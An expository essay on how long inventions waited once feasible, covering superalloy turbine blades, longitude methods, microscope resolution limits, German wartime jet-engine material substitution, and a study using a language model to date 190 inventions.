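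Coatings protect the surface of the alloy. Engineers had reduced the chromium in alloys to make them stronger, but this left them open to attack by hot gas and salt, and sea spray badly damaged helicopter engines in the Vietnam War. Engineers first coated blades with an aluminium-rich layer about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which resisted oxidation but was brittle. Later they added a ceramic layer up to 0.25 mm thick to keep out heat, which lets the gas run at least 55 to 170 °C hotter. Many experts had doubted that a brittle ceramic would stay on a metal that expands by a different amount, but the aluminium-rich coatings already in use held it in place.

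Power stations have adopted many of the same methods. The Neuchâtel plant converted only 17% of its fuel's energy into electricity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Gas Turbines Have Become by Far the Best Choice*. ASME's *The New Dawn of Turbomachinery* reports that today's best plants convert more than 60%, though they also use the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine.

### From a recipe to a production blade

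Choosing an alloy's ingredients often takes less time than the rest of its development. Schafrik and Sprague say that development programmes commonly took 10 to 20 years, including engineering and scaling up production, and that many failed.

Titanium aluminide, a compound with half the density of nickel alloys, took a long time to develop for turbine blades, partly because its composition was hard to control. The National Research Council's *Materials Needs and R&D Strategy for Future Military Aerospace Propulsion Systems* (2011) traces the effort back to the 1970s. General Electric had a promising version by the late 1980s and ran blades made of it in an engine in 1993. The aluminium content had to stay between 32 and 33.5% by weight, but suppliers could control it only to within 3 percentage points either way, so the company had to develop a heat treatment that made blades behave alike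 despite the variation.

By 1997 General Electric had a complete design method and acceptable cost estimates for titanium aluminide, but it still didn't use the material in a new engine, because the benefits were uncertain and the supply chain was immature. For the next seven years only Japanese government money kept its research going. The company chose titanium aluminide for its GEnx airliner engine in 2004. Twenty years of research, testing and certification cost the company about $40 million, and setting up production cost more than $85 million.

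Computers have helped metallurgists choose alloy compositions since the 1960s, when a program called Phacomp used the theory of electrons in solids to identify compositions likely to grow brittle plates. By 2008 Rolls-Royce was using thermodynamic models to design an alloy for turbine discs, and a Japanese research programme had found several blade alloys by combining data-driven models with a few key experiments. These methods surely saved many trial melts, but the evidence that they have greatly shortened the whole process of getting an alloy into an engine is much weaker. If General Electric had been able to compute its titanium aluminide composition in 1980, it might have saved most of a decade, but it would still have had to solve the casting problems, test the blades and find a supplier.

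Foundry capacity limits the supply of even well-established alloys. Engine shortages held back aircraft production for about two years, but Argus' *Jet engines driving nickel, PQ titanium demand* (2026) reports that the shortages were easing by August 2026. CFM International delivered 1,030 LEAP engines in the first half of 2026, up from 729 a year earlier. More melting and casting capacity is due between late 2027 and 2030, including a turbine foundry in France in 2027. Aircraft engine makers will have to share alloy supplies with defence companies and power-station builders.

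The ingredients are also scarce. One widely used single-crystal alloy contains 3% rhenium, a metal obtained only as a by-product of processing certain copper and molybdenum ores. Pratt & Whitney would not commit to the alloy until it had a long-term contract with a Chilean mining company. In 2026 rhenium was again in short supply, along with tantalum, hafnium and several other metals that superalloys need.

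## Instruments that had to come before a discovery

Metallurgists improved nickel alloys for years before anyone could see the crystals that strengthened them, because they could measure creep. Inventors who cannot measure the property they care about are worse off. Nobody can use an effect that cannot be detected. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but astronomers could learn nothing from them until the LIGO detectors picked one up in 2015. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, puts the movement that LIGO had to measure at a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Measurement is also necessary for controlling a process. Mirror makers could not measure the results of their polishing well enough before John Hadley's test, and ordinary chemical analysis could not measure the purity of germanium well enough to guide its purification.

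### Longitude at sea

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator can work out a ship's longitude, or how far east or west it is, by comparing the local time, found from the Sun or stars, with the time at Greenwich. An error of four seconds in Greenwich time puts the calculated position off by one minute of longitude (a sixtieth of a degree), which is one nautical mile at the equator and about 0.6 at the latitude of London.

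Governments wanted a way to find longitude at sea long before one existed. Spain offered a reward in 1567, and in 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree at the end of a voyage to the West Indies. Half a degree of longitude corresponds to two minutes of time, so over a six-week voyage a clock could gain or lose at most a little under three seconds a day.

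There were two serious ways to carry Greenwich time to sea. One used the Moon as the clock and the other used an actual clock. (Jupiter's moons also keep time, and surveyors used them on land, but nobody could hold a telescope steady enough on a ship.)

### The Moon as a clock

The Moon moves eastwards past the stars by about 33 minutes of arc an hour, roughly its own width. Johannes Werner, a German astronomer, proposed in the early sixteenth century that a navigator could measure the angle between the Moon and a star and look up the time at which that angle occurs. The idea was sound, but the Earth turns about 27 times as fast as the Moon moves, so an error of one minute of arc in the angle becomes 27 minutes of longitude. Winning the full reward required keeping the combined error of the instrument and the tables below 1.1 minutes of arc, about a thirtieth of the Moon's width.

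Werner's contemporaries could not measure angles that well from a moving deck. Hadley, the telescope-maker, largely solved this in 1731 with the octant, which used two mirrors to bring the images of two objects together, so the ship's motion shifted both images equally and they stayed in contact. A careful observer could measure an angle to within a minute or two of arc. The sextant, a version with a longer scale, followed in the 1750s, and Jesse Ramsden's dividing engine later made accurate scales much easier to produce.

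Predicting the Moon's position took longer. The Sun's gravity disturbs its orbit in a pattern that takes some 18 years to repeat. Edmond Halley, who became Astronomer Royal in 1720 at the age of 63, set out to observe a full cycle and did. Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer, used a quicker method in the 1750s, adjusting Leonhard Euler's equations for the Moon's motion to fit observations. His tables were usually accurate to about a minute of arc.

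If the tables and the octant were each wrong by one minute of arc, independently, the combined error would be √2, or about 1.4, minutes of arc. That gives an error of 39 minutes of longitude, which just misses the standard for the full reward. A navigator could reduce the octant's share of the error by averaging several sightings, but this would not reduce the tables' share.

The calculation also took about four hours at first. The navigator had to correct for the Moon's closeness to Earth, which shifts its apparent position by up to a degree depending on where the observer stands. The *Nautical Almanac*, first issued for 1767, shortened the work by printing the angles in advance for every three hours of Greenwich time.

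Better theory spared Mayer some of the waiting, since he did not need 18 years of his own observations. But he still needed observations from observatories that had taken decades to build their catalogues of star positions.

### Harrison's watch

John Harrison, a joiner and clockmaker, presented his first design for a sea clock in 1730. Pendulum clocks already kept excellent time on land, but a ship's motion disturbs a pendulum. A sea clock therefore has to use a balance, a wheel that swings back and forth against a spring, but a balance is much more sensitive to heat than a pendulum.

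A steel spring loses roughly 0.024% of its stiffness for each degree Celsius of warming. The rate of the balance depends on the square root of the stiffness, so the rate falls by about half that percentage, and the clock loses about ten seconds a day for each degree. A ship sailing from an English winter to the Caribbean might warm by 20 degrees. Its clock would lose about 200 seconds a day and reach the error allowed for the whole voyage in about fourteen hours.

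Harrison's remedy was a strip of brass riveted to a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel, so the strip bends as it warms. This movement pushed two pins along the spring, shortening the part that was free to flex, which made the spring stiffer again. For a 20-degree change, the pins had to shorten that part by about half a percent.

To adjust the compensation, Harrison had to measure errors of a second or so a day. He had no better clock to compare his own with, so he timed stars disappearing behind a neighbour's chimney, which each star does 3 minutes and 56 seconds earlier every night. Like the three-plate method for flat surfaces, this gave him a standard without a more accurate tool.

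John Harrison's first three sea clocks were large machines, and he worked on the third for about nineteen years. He then built a watch about 13 cm across, now called H4, with a balance that made five beats a second. The slow roll of a ship disturbs a fast balance less than a slow one. H4 also had diamond parts to reduce friction and a small secondary spring, rewound every seven and a half seconds, that kept the driving force even.

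His son William took H4 to Jamaica on HMS *Deptford* in 1761. After correction for its usual daily loss, the watch was only about five seconds out on arrival. A steady loss does not make a watch less useful, because the navigator can add it back. But the Board of Longitude, which administered the reward, had not agreed the allowance beforehand, and nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check the result. For the second trial, to Barbados in 1764, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne went ahead to fix the island's longitude from Jupiter's moons. H4 was 39 seconds out after 47 days, which is just under ten minutes of longitude and about a third of the error the reward allowed. Maskelyne tried the Moon method on the same expedition and came within about half a degree.

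Most of what Harrison needed was already available in 1730, with the possible exception of good spring steel. Benjamin Huntsman, a Doncaster clockmaker, began melting steel in crucibles in about 1740 to make it more uniform, but it is hard to say how much this contributed to Harrison's watch, H4. Starting with a fast-beating watch could probably have saved Harrison twenty years, though each sea trial would still have taken months.

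H4 was closer to a working example than a practical device. The London watchmaker Larcum Kendall spent more than two years copying it, for £450. By 1766 Pierre Le Roy, in France, had moved the temperature compensation into the balance, and the London makers John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw used simpler versions of this design to bring the price below £100. Navigators kept finding longitude by the Moon until about 1850 because a sextant and an almanac were much cheaper than a watch. With two methods available, a delay in either the watch or the lunar tables could not have held up navigation by itself.

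### Seeing past half a wavelength

Microscope-makers had no such choice at first. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the instrument-maker Carl Zeiss, showed that a perfect lens still has a limit. Light passing through a pattern of fine lines spreads into separate beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens must collect at least two of them to form an image of the pattern. If the lens accepts light up to an angle θ from its axis, in a medium of refractive index n, the best arrangement sends one beam in at each edge. The finest spacing it can show is then

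d = λ / (2n sin θ)

where λ is the wavelength. Opticians call n sin θ the numerical aperture. With oil between the lens and the specimen it reaches about 1.4, so green light of 550 nanometres gives 550 / 2.8, or about 200 nanometres. Most bacteria are larger than this. Most viruses are smaller, and no improvement in grinding could make their structure visible.

Waves shorter than those of visible light can resolve finer detail. Electrons behave as waves, and their wavelength in nanometres is about 1.23 divided by the square root of the accelerating voltage. At 60,000 volts, it is 0.005 nanometres, about a hundred thousand times shorter than that of green light. However, magnetic lenses blur the image unless they accept only a narrow cone of electrons. With a numerical aperture of 0.01, the resolution limit is 0.25 nanometres.

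Ernst Ruska, an engineering student in Berlin, built an electron microscope with Max Knoll in 1931, and in 1933 he built an improved one that outperformed light microscopes. These microscopes needed coils that could focus electrons, a steady high voltage and a good vacuum. Hans Busch had worked out the theory of the coils in the 1920s, and makers of radio tubes had been using adequate pumps since 1912. Krauss says the 1933 instrument cost about 500 Reichsmarks, or $2,800 in 2025 money, a figure that presumably leaves out the laboratory's existing pumps and power supply.

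In Krauss's account, inventors such as Ruska set out to overcome a known defect in an existing tool, but Ruska came to the problem from work on oscilloscopes for studying high voltages. At first he did not know that electrons had a wavelength, and he was disappointed to learn that they did until he calculated how short it was.

Once the electron microscope worked, the specimens limited what biologists could see. Electrons barely pass through matter, so a slice of tissue has to be less than about 100 nanometres thick. Viruses are small enough to view whole, and biologists had photographed them by the end of the 1930s. Cells had to be sliced, and biologists couldn't cut them thinly enough until around 1950, when they had better cutting machines and glass knives. They also couldn't view living cells, because the inside of the microscope is a vacuum.

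Fluorescence microscopes got past Abbe's limit with ordinary light. In 1994 Stefan Hell proposed scanning a specimen with a laser that makes dye molecules glow, along with a second, ring-shaped beam that switches off the glow everywhere except at the centre. The light still blurs, but the operator knows that it came from the small central spot. The resolution becomes

d = λ / (2n sin θ × √(1 + I/Iₛ))

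where I is the intensity of the ring and Iₛ is the intensity that switches off about half of the glow. A ring 24 times as bright as Iₛ makes the spot five times smaller, about 40 nanometres.

A second method, which Eric Betzig and others demonstrated in 2006, lights up only a few molecules at a time. Each appears as a blur with a standard deviation of about 100 nanometres, but researchers can locate its centre much more precisely. The error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photons, so 400 photons give 100/20, or 5 nanometres. A computer then combines thousands of pictures into one image. The first images took hours to collect. The method needed fluorescent molecules that light can switch on and cameras sensitive enough to record single molecules. The switchable proteins Betzig used had existed for only a few years, so the work could hardly have been done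 much sooner. Hell's idea might have come earlier than it did, since lasers date from 1960.

### How often the instrument came first

Several researchers have tried to count such cases. In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) compiled 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won science Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022 and 228 from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Krauss classified each discovery using its main publication. A quarter of the discoveries involved no experiment, but every Nobel discovery used a "sophisticated" method or instrument.

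That result is weak evidence about instruments, because the category includes statistics and mathematics. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes counts because it used mathematics, and statistical methods appear in 62% of the discoveries. Almost any modern physics paper would probably qualify. The study also did not compare the discoveries with ordinary research.

For *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026), Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann trained a program to identify papers whose main contribution was a new method and ran it on more than 3 million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, with a sharp turn in the early 1990s as cheap computers spread. Methods papers made up 30–50% of the total at every level of citation, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%. Much of the growth was probably in software and statistics, which do not have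 to wait for parts to be machined.

*Discovery tools* uses a narrower definition. Of the 533 Nobel discoveries, 149 were new methods or tools. The ten most productive, including X-ray diffraction and the particle accelerator, each contributed to at least four later prizes, and most cost under $1,000 to develop in 2025 money. Some tools led to others. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge in 1924 because existing microscopes could not measure small enough particles, and his student Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, to address the ultracentrifuge's shortcomings. However, Krauss chose these tools because they succeeded, and concedes that failed methods are rarely published. The historical account also contains errors, such as placing Jack Kilby at Bell Labs when he invented his microchip at Texas Instruments.

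A stronger claim is that discoveries follow soon after the tool. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds that about one in six of more than 750 major discoveries involved a reported stroke of luck. It argues that a new tool usually made the luck possible, so others with the same tool could have found the same thing. One of its examples is Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays with a discharge tube in 1895. Others could have made that discovery, but the equipment was not new. Hittorf had been making highly evacuated tubes since 1869, about a quarter of a century earlier.

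Astronomy offers better evidence on timing. Harwit's *Cosmic Discovery* (1981, reissued 2019) concluded that major discoveries tend to follow new observing technology and often have little to do with current theory. His original list had 43 cosmic phenomena, according to NASA's *Historical Perspective*. *The Exploration of the Unknown*, by Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, reports that Harwit found discoveries usually peaked within five years of the technology's arrival. This finding could have turned out false, unlike the finding that every discovery used some method. Still, astronomers introduce new equipment so often that some discoveries would fall within five years of it by chance.

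Wilkinson and colleagues list 17 key discoveries in radio astronomy and find that 11 were not a direct result of theory. Theorists had predicted two of those 11, but observers made them independently. Wilkinson's team chose the discoveries themselves, in a paper arguing for a new telescope, the Square Kilometre Array. Harwit also counted how many phenomena astronomers had rediscovered with different kinds of instrument, to estimate how many remained to be found. Those rediscoveries show that a missing instrument does not always block a discovery, because some phenomena, like longitude, can be found by more than one method.

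Instruments have often proved most useful for something their builders had not planned. Engineers built the Arecibo radio telescope to study the upper atmosphere, and astronomers later used it to find the first known planets outside the solar system. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016) examines *National Geographic*'s list of the Hubble Space Telescope's top ten discoveries and finds that half were unplanned, including dark energy, the only one to win a Nobel Prize. Only one of the ten had been a key project in the proposal to fund the telescope.

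## Designing around shortages in wartime

War is a useful test of how far designers can do without a material or a precise tool, because governments at war pay for work that no ordinary customer would. Lack of money or demand explains much of the delay in many of the earlier cases, but far less in wartime. The test is a little too easy, though, because wartime shortages are usually of things that people know how to make but can't get enough of. German engineers in the 1940s knew what nickel would do for a turbine blade and had to manage with less of it, whereas James Gregory's opticians lacked a mirror test that nobody had invented.

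Germany's main jet engine was the Junkers Jumo 004, which powered the Messerschmitt 262 fighter. German firms built more than 6,500 jet engines during the war, nine times Britain's total according to Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale*, and about 6,000 were Jumo 004s.

### Taking the nickel out of a jet engine

Junkers first ran the 004A, the original version of its Jumo 004 turbojet, in October 1940. Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* says that the engineers worked without restrictions on materials and used more nickel, cobalt and molybdenum than mass production would allow. Soon afterwards, they began designing the 004B to use less of these metals. A document from October 1941 gives the saving per engine as 60 kg of nickel and 100 kg of total weight.

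The turbine blades were the hardest parts to change because they had to resist creep. In 1939 a Junkers metallurgist chose an alloy called Tinidur for them. Junkers later switched to Cromadur, which used manganese instead of nickel.

| Alloy | Nickel | Chromium | Manganese | Titanium | Vanadium | Iron (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinidur | 30% | 15% | 0.7% | 2% | none | 51% |
| Cromadur | 0.2% | 12% | 18% | none | 0.65% | 68% |

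Like nickel, manganese keeps iron in a crystal structure that resists creep fairly well, but it was not a full replacement for nickel. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, says that German metallurgists tried many times but never found an alloy of home-produced materials as heat-resistant as Britain's Nimonic.

Engineers made up some of the difference by cooling the blades. The first production engines had solid blades, but later ones had hollow, air-cooled blades made from sheet metal, which workers either pressed into a deep, narrow cup or folded and welded along the edge. An Allied team visited a Junkers plant in Strasbourg in December 1944. Its report, *Descripion of Junkers .004 (203)* (Den Hartog, Roop and colleagues, 1944), records a belief that hollow blades saved material but were inferior to solid ones. It also mentions trouble with vibration.

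The combustion chambers used a cruder substitute, flame tubes of mild steel that Junkers sprayed with aluminium and baked to stop them oxidising. According to Price, in *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the tubes slowly buckled as the engine ran. Heat also distorted the turbine casing, so the engineers had to widen the gap around the blade tips from a nominal 2 mm to as much as 6.5 mm. Gas that escaped through the gap did little work, like the steam that leaked past James Watt's piston.

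### Twenty-five hours

The 004B had a very short life. Published figures range from 10 to 50 hours, and much of the variation arises because they describe engines from different dates. Price says that pre-production engines rarely ran for more than 10 hours before mechanics had to replace them. Engine life was still below 20 hours in the spring of 1944 and reached a nominal 25 hours in June.

Russell's review of Hermione Giffard's history *Making Jet Engines in World War II* also gives 25 hours between overhauls, compared with 150 for Britain's Welland engine. Poor quality kept about a third of the German engines from ever entering service. These figures don't separate the effect of the materials from that of hurried design and untrained labour. A post in the forum thread *Messerschmitt Me 262* claims that American engineers later got up to 150 hours in flight from Jumo 004s just by using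 better materials. If so, the substitute materials had cut the engine's possible life by about five-sixths, but the post cites no source for those tests.

In return, Germany got an engine that was quick to make. Russell reports Giffard's figures of 700 hours of labour for a Jumo 004 and 3,000 for a piston engine, though BMW had cut the labour for some of its piston engines to 1,250 hours by the end of the war. Giffard argues that Germany built jet engines largely to replace more expensive piston engines, and regards the jets as "ersatz", or inferior substitutes.

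Budrass objects strongly to that word. Germans had bad memories of the ersatz goods of the First World War, and engineers afterwards insisted that home-produced materials should perform as well as imported ones. Budrass thinks the engines' short life was a sensible choice. An investigation in 1942 found that a Messerschmitt 109 on the Eastern Front lasted an average of 65 hours before it was lost or wrecked, and a Focke-Wulf 190 in the west only 25. Yet the rules required engines to run 100 hours between overhauls.

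Whether a short-lived engine saves labour depends on how long the aircraft survives. The Messerschmitt 262 had two engines, which together took 1,400 hours of labour to make. If the aircraft lasts 25 flying hours, it needs only that pair, which takes less than half the labour of one 3,000-hour piston engine. If it lasts 65 flying hours and mechanics replace the engines every 25, it needs three pairs, or 4,200 hours of labour, and the piston engine takes less. Allowing for the third of jet engines that never entered service raises the two totals to 2,100 and 6,300 hours. The jets take more labour than BMW's 1,250-hour engine in both cases. The military reason for having them was that they were much faster.

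Budrass's defence is weaker on reliability. In May 1943 the Air Ministry's head of engine development told colleagues that the 004B was more mature than any piston engine. That claim is hard to reconcile with engines that rarely lasted ten hours. Pilots had to move the throttles gently or risk a fire. Price also reports that the aircraft's tyres, made from synthetic and reclaimed rubber, often burst in heavy landings at around 100 knots.

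The low labour figure also doesn't show who did the work. According to the Deutsches Museum's *Turbojet engine*, about 2,400 of the engines came from the underground Mittelwerk factory, where the Nazi regime used prisoners as labourers. Thousands of slave workers died building underground factories like it.

### How much time the redesign cost

Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the delay came from the change of materials. Junkers took 44 months to get from the first run of the 004A to a design it could freeze for mass production, in June 1944. But it developed the 004B while still testing the 004A, so not all of the time spent on the redesign was added delay. There was also little hurry for part of that period, because in 1942 senior Luftwaffe officers saw no immediate use for a jet fighter.

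The delay after May 1943 is easier to measure. Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production, decided that month to mass-produce the engine, and the Luftwaffe expected its first batch of aircraft in January 1944 and 60 a month by the end of May. The engineers were still correcting faults that spring, so the engine was about five months late. By September more than a hundred airframes stood idle without engines. Price calculates that Hitler's order to use the aircraft as a bomber, which is often blamed for the delay, held back the first fighter unit by less than three weeks.

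Junkers probably spent some of those five months on faults that had little to do with nickel. In late 1943 the turbine began to resonate (its vibrations built up at certain speeds), and Junkers had to consult Max Bentele, an engineer from its rival Heinkel.

Britain, which had nickel alloys, is a rough comparison. Its first jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, joined a squadron in July 1944, the same month that the first Messerschmitt 262 bomber unit became operational. The shortage therefore didn't put Germany behind Britain. But Britain had given its jets a fairly low priority, so the shortage may still have delayed Germany's.

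### Was nickel really that scarce?

The Jumo 004 used little of Germany's nickel, although engineers often explain its hollow blades as a response to the nickel shortage. A doctoral researcher's post in the forum thread *early german gas turbine development* tests this explanation with figures from Antony Kay's history of German jets and the US Strategic Bombing Survey. The whole production run of about 6,010 engines used some 40 tonnes of nickel, or 6.7 kg each, which was less than half of one per cent of Germany's 1944 supply of 10,900 tonnes.

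For the number of engines that Germany planned to build, removing nickel from parts other than the blades was worthwhile, but hollow blades added little to the saving. Germany hoped to have about 83,000 Jumo and BMW jets by January 1946. The jets would have needed about 250 tonnes of nickel with hollow blades and about 820 with solid ones, a difference of only 5% of the 1944 supply. Junkers saved 60 kg of nickel per engine in moving from the 004A to the 004B, and an extra 60 kg in every planned engine would have required about 5,000 tonnes more.

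Ease of manufacture is a plausible reason for adopting hollow blades anyway, because unskilled workers could press or fold sheet metal much faster than skilled ones could machine a solid blade. The forum post also suggests that the substitute partly caused the shortage. BMW had run a supercharger with air-cooled hollow blades at 900 °C in 1938. Since officials knew that such blades worked, they could demand engines with very little nickel and send the metal elsewhere. A 1944 specification for BMW's jet engine asked for no more than about 0.6 kg of nickel and 500 hours of labour. However, the annual totals may hide some bad months, because nickel supplies varied a lot between 1942 and 1944.

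### Olson's argument

The American economist Mancur Olson made a general case against the idea of essential materials in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a study of Britain's food supply in the Napoleonic Wars and both World Wars. He thought the loss of a material should be measured by the cost of adjusting to it, whereas people who call a material essential usually point to some vital product that contains it. A country uses most materials for many purposes and can give up the trivial ones first. For the rest, it can look for another source, another material or another way of meeting the same need. The cost of these adjustments is usually far smaller than the value of everything made with the material.

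Britain imported much of its food, so a blockade looked likely to starve it. In wartime, farmers ploughed up pasture to plant grain and potatoes, which feed many more people per acre than cattle do. The country avoided starvation, but it had to give up some meat and put more labour into farming.

German nickel fits this argument well. Jet engines were vital and needed so little nickel that officials could have supplied them by cutting another use. In *Necessity is the mother of inventors (my PhD lecture, 12.12.2017)*, Korhonen (2017) calls such cases "quasi-scarcities", in which enough of a resource exists but the people who need it have no right to it. Korhonen thinks Junkers could have used political pressure to get more nickel, but did not try because it expected the new blades to work soon.

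Olson's reasoning has two weak points. A country at war may not have time to adjust, and the argument assumes that some substitute exists at a bearable cost. That assumption is fair for wheat, since people can eat potatoes instead, but much less safe for a part for which only one known alloy is durable enough.

### Silver, bearings, rubber and a cheap gun

The most direct wartime substitution was probably silver for copper. The American atomic bomb project separated uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with large electromagnets, whose windings would have used copper that the munitions industry needed. In 1942 the project arranged to borrow silver from the US Treasury instead, and it eventually borrowed about 13,300 tonnes. Silver conducts electricity about 6% better than copper but is 17% denser, so a silver winding with the same resistance weighs about 11% more. The silver therefore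 replaced about 12,000 tonnes of copper.

At wartime prices, that much copper would have cost around $3 million, while the silver was worth about $300 million. No private firm would have considered the exchange, but the government already owned the silver and was not using it for anything else. The project lost very little performance by using silver instead of copper, and the government got nearly all of the silver back, the last of it in 1970.

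Ball bearings were a harder test of Olson's view, and he discussed the bombing of German industry himself. Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, and American bombers attacked the town in August and October 1943. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later put the lost output at 38% after the first raid and 67% after the second. German firms used up their stocks, bought bearings from Sweden, moved machines to other towns and redesigned some equipment to use plain bearings, in which a shaft turns in a smooth sleeve. After the war the Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

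That result supports Olson, but the attacks paused too soon to be a full test. The Americans lost 60 bombers in the October raid and did not return in force for four months. Speer believed that steady attacks would have crippled the arms industry. Plain bearings also cause more friction and need more oil than ball bearings, so they could not have replaced them everywhere.

Synthetic rubber worked as a substitute for natural rubber, but took years to produce in large quantities. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The government spent about $700 million on synthetic rubber factories, and output rose from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1945. The country rationed tyres and petrol in the meantime. Synthetic rubber heats up more than natural rubber as it flexes, so large lorry tyres still needed a good deal of natural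 rubber.

Britain's Sten gun was designed to be made without accurate machining. Britain needed submachine guns quickly after its army lost much of its equipment in France in 1940. The Sten's designers worked out which dimensions mattered, which the Springfield armoury had been slow to do. The gun fired a pistol cartridge weak enough for the weight of the bolt alone to hold the breech closed while the bullet left the barrel, so it needed no closely fitted locking parts. Small workshops could press and weld most of it from sheet and tube. Factories made around four million Stens at two or three pounds each, compared with the £50 or so Britain had paid for each American Thompson gun. The Sten had a short range, often jammed, usually because of its magazine, and could go off if dropped.

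### Too late, or not at all

Some wartime substitutes arrived too late to help. Germany designed the Heinkel 162 jet fighter in September 1944 around the steel and wood it still had. The aircraft was developed hastily and tested poorly, and the war ended within eight months of its design. The Messerschmitt 262 did not reach its units in large numbers until the Luftwaffe was short of trained pilots. The Luftwaffe had received more than 500 by January 1945, but only about sixty were serving with operational units.

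Other materials had no good substitute. German aviation fuel depended on tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops petrol from detonating too early in the cylinder. It came from two plants that could make 3,600 tonnes a year. One German aerospace engineer later thought the additive mattered more to the war than ball bearings. Bombers never damaged the plants, so nobody can say whether chemists would have found an alternative in time.

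Chromium in jet engines is a stronger peacetime example. A National Academies report from the mid-1990s states that alloys containing chromium made up much of an engine's weight and had no substitutes at the time. The committee's answer to a possible loss of supply was a stockpile that would last about two years, long enough to build new chromium refineries. In Olson's terms, the United States could replace its source of chromium but had no substitute for the metal itself.

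Wartime history probably makes substitution look easier than it is. Korhonen points out that businesses and societies that could not overcome a shortage have often ceased to exist, so the surviving examples are mostly successes.

### Borrowed tools

Korhonen compared the hollow turbine blade with flash smelting, a way of refining copper. The Finnish company Outokumpu developed the method just after the war, when the company was short of electricity. Ordinary electric furnaces use a lot of power. In flash smelting, fine particles of ore burn as they fall through the furnace, and the sulphur in them supplies much of the heat. At one point the method produced as much as 60% of the world's newly mined copper.

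In both cases the technology was nearly ready before the shortage, and rival teams elsewhere had considered the same ideas but chosen other designs because those performed better. Korhonen concludes that scarcity at most slightly sped up the adoption of solutions that already existed. The other wartime cases fit this conclusion fairly well.

| Substitute | What its users gave up | What already existed |
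|---|---|---|
| Jumo 004B's materials | engine life, reliability, some compressed air | cartridge-making presses, cooled supercharger blades |
| Silver windings | use of $300 million in silver, slightly more weight | the Treasury's silver, ordinary metalworking |
| Plain bearings | low friction, engineers' time | plain bearings, which are ancient |
| Synthetic rubber | tyre life, about three years | a German recipe from around 1930, oil refineries |
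| Sten gun | range, safety, reliability | presses and welding equipment |
| Flash smelting | some performance | burners from coal power stations |

Rubber was the slowest of the American and British substitutions and needed the most new construction. Even for rubber, chemists had the basic recipe before the war, and the engineers' main task was to make it work on a huge scale.

Several of the borrowed tools came from unrelated trades. Makers of cups and cartridge cases had learned how to press a flat metal disc into a long, thin-walled tube without tearing it, and Junkers could use their methods to make hollow blades. The demand for jet engines could not have produced those methods in time, because nobody designing a turbine in 1930 had a reason to pay for better cartridge presses. A designer who knew more about other industries might have spotted the connection earlier. If the presses had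 not existed, Junkers would have had to develop them first or stay with solid blades.

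## How long inventions waited once they were possible

Junkers could press hollow turbine blades because cartridge-makers had already worked out how. Historians tend to pick cases like this because they make good stories, so such examples are a poor guide to how long inventions usually wait once the necessary parts exist. In May 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to measure the usual wait. He asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, how early a skilled team with the tools of the period could have built each of 190 inventions within five years.

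The model dated 166 of the inventions, giving each an earliest plausible date, when such a team might just have managed it, and an earliest straightforward date, when the job would have been fairly easy. Of these inventions, 64% actually appeared within 50 years of the plausible date, and 90% within 50 years of the straightforward date. Thirty had an average gap of more than 100 years, and 29 of those were from before 1900. The missing prerequisite was a technology far more often than a piece of science.

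The aeroplane is a typical example of a short wait. According to the blog Marginal Revolution, it needed an engine powerful for its weight, which became available in about 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about fifteen years later. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who co-writes the blog, concludes that people usually invent useful things fairly quickly once they can.

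Whether inventions came quickly depends on which of the two dates is used. The straightforward date suits a question about ordinary competent engineers. An exceptionally good inventor would presumably aim for the plausible date, and about 60 of the 166 inventions came more than 50 years after their plausible dates, even though 50 years is a generous definition of "quickly".

### Which inventions made the list

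Potter had compiled the list for an earlier essay, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history. He kept only those from 1800 to 1970. This leaves out John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 and Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, two of the best-known candidates for a late invention. It also leaves out anything that people could have made by 1970 but didn't. An invention that became possible in 1940 can show a gap of thirty years at most, because the list ends in 1970.

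Important inventions probably have shorter gaps than minor ones, since more people work on them. In the earlier essay, Potter found that 105 of the 190 inventions had attracted more than one plausibly independent effort, counting workable descriptions as well as attempts to build one. In 72 cases, at least two of the efforts succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. An invention that several people reach separately is unlikely to have been overlooked for centuries. But effort doesn't guarantee a short wait. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831.

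There are two possible explanations for the shortage of century-long gaps after 1900. Crawford (2019), in an essay on the bicycle, argues that several funded teams now rush to market as soon as an innovation looks possible, so gaps of several decades have become much rarer. Another is that twentieth-century inventions often relied on recent parts. An electronic computer built in 1945, for example, could not have been a century late, because the vacuum tube amplifier was less than forty years old.

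*Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports that the lag between a scientific finding and its use in a clean energy patent grew from about five years in the 1980s to about eight more recently.

### Can a language model judge what was possible?

Potter asked for a working example, so if the real date is that of a practical device, as with Edison's lamp, some of the gap is ordinary development. He also let the imaginary team invent one simple precursor, such as Sprengel's mercury pump for the lamp. Both rules lengthen the gap by making the earliest possible date earlier, so they can't explain why most of the gaps were short.

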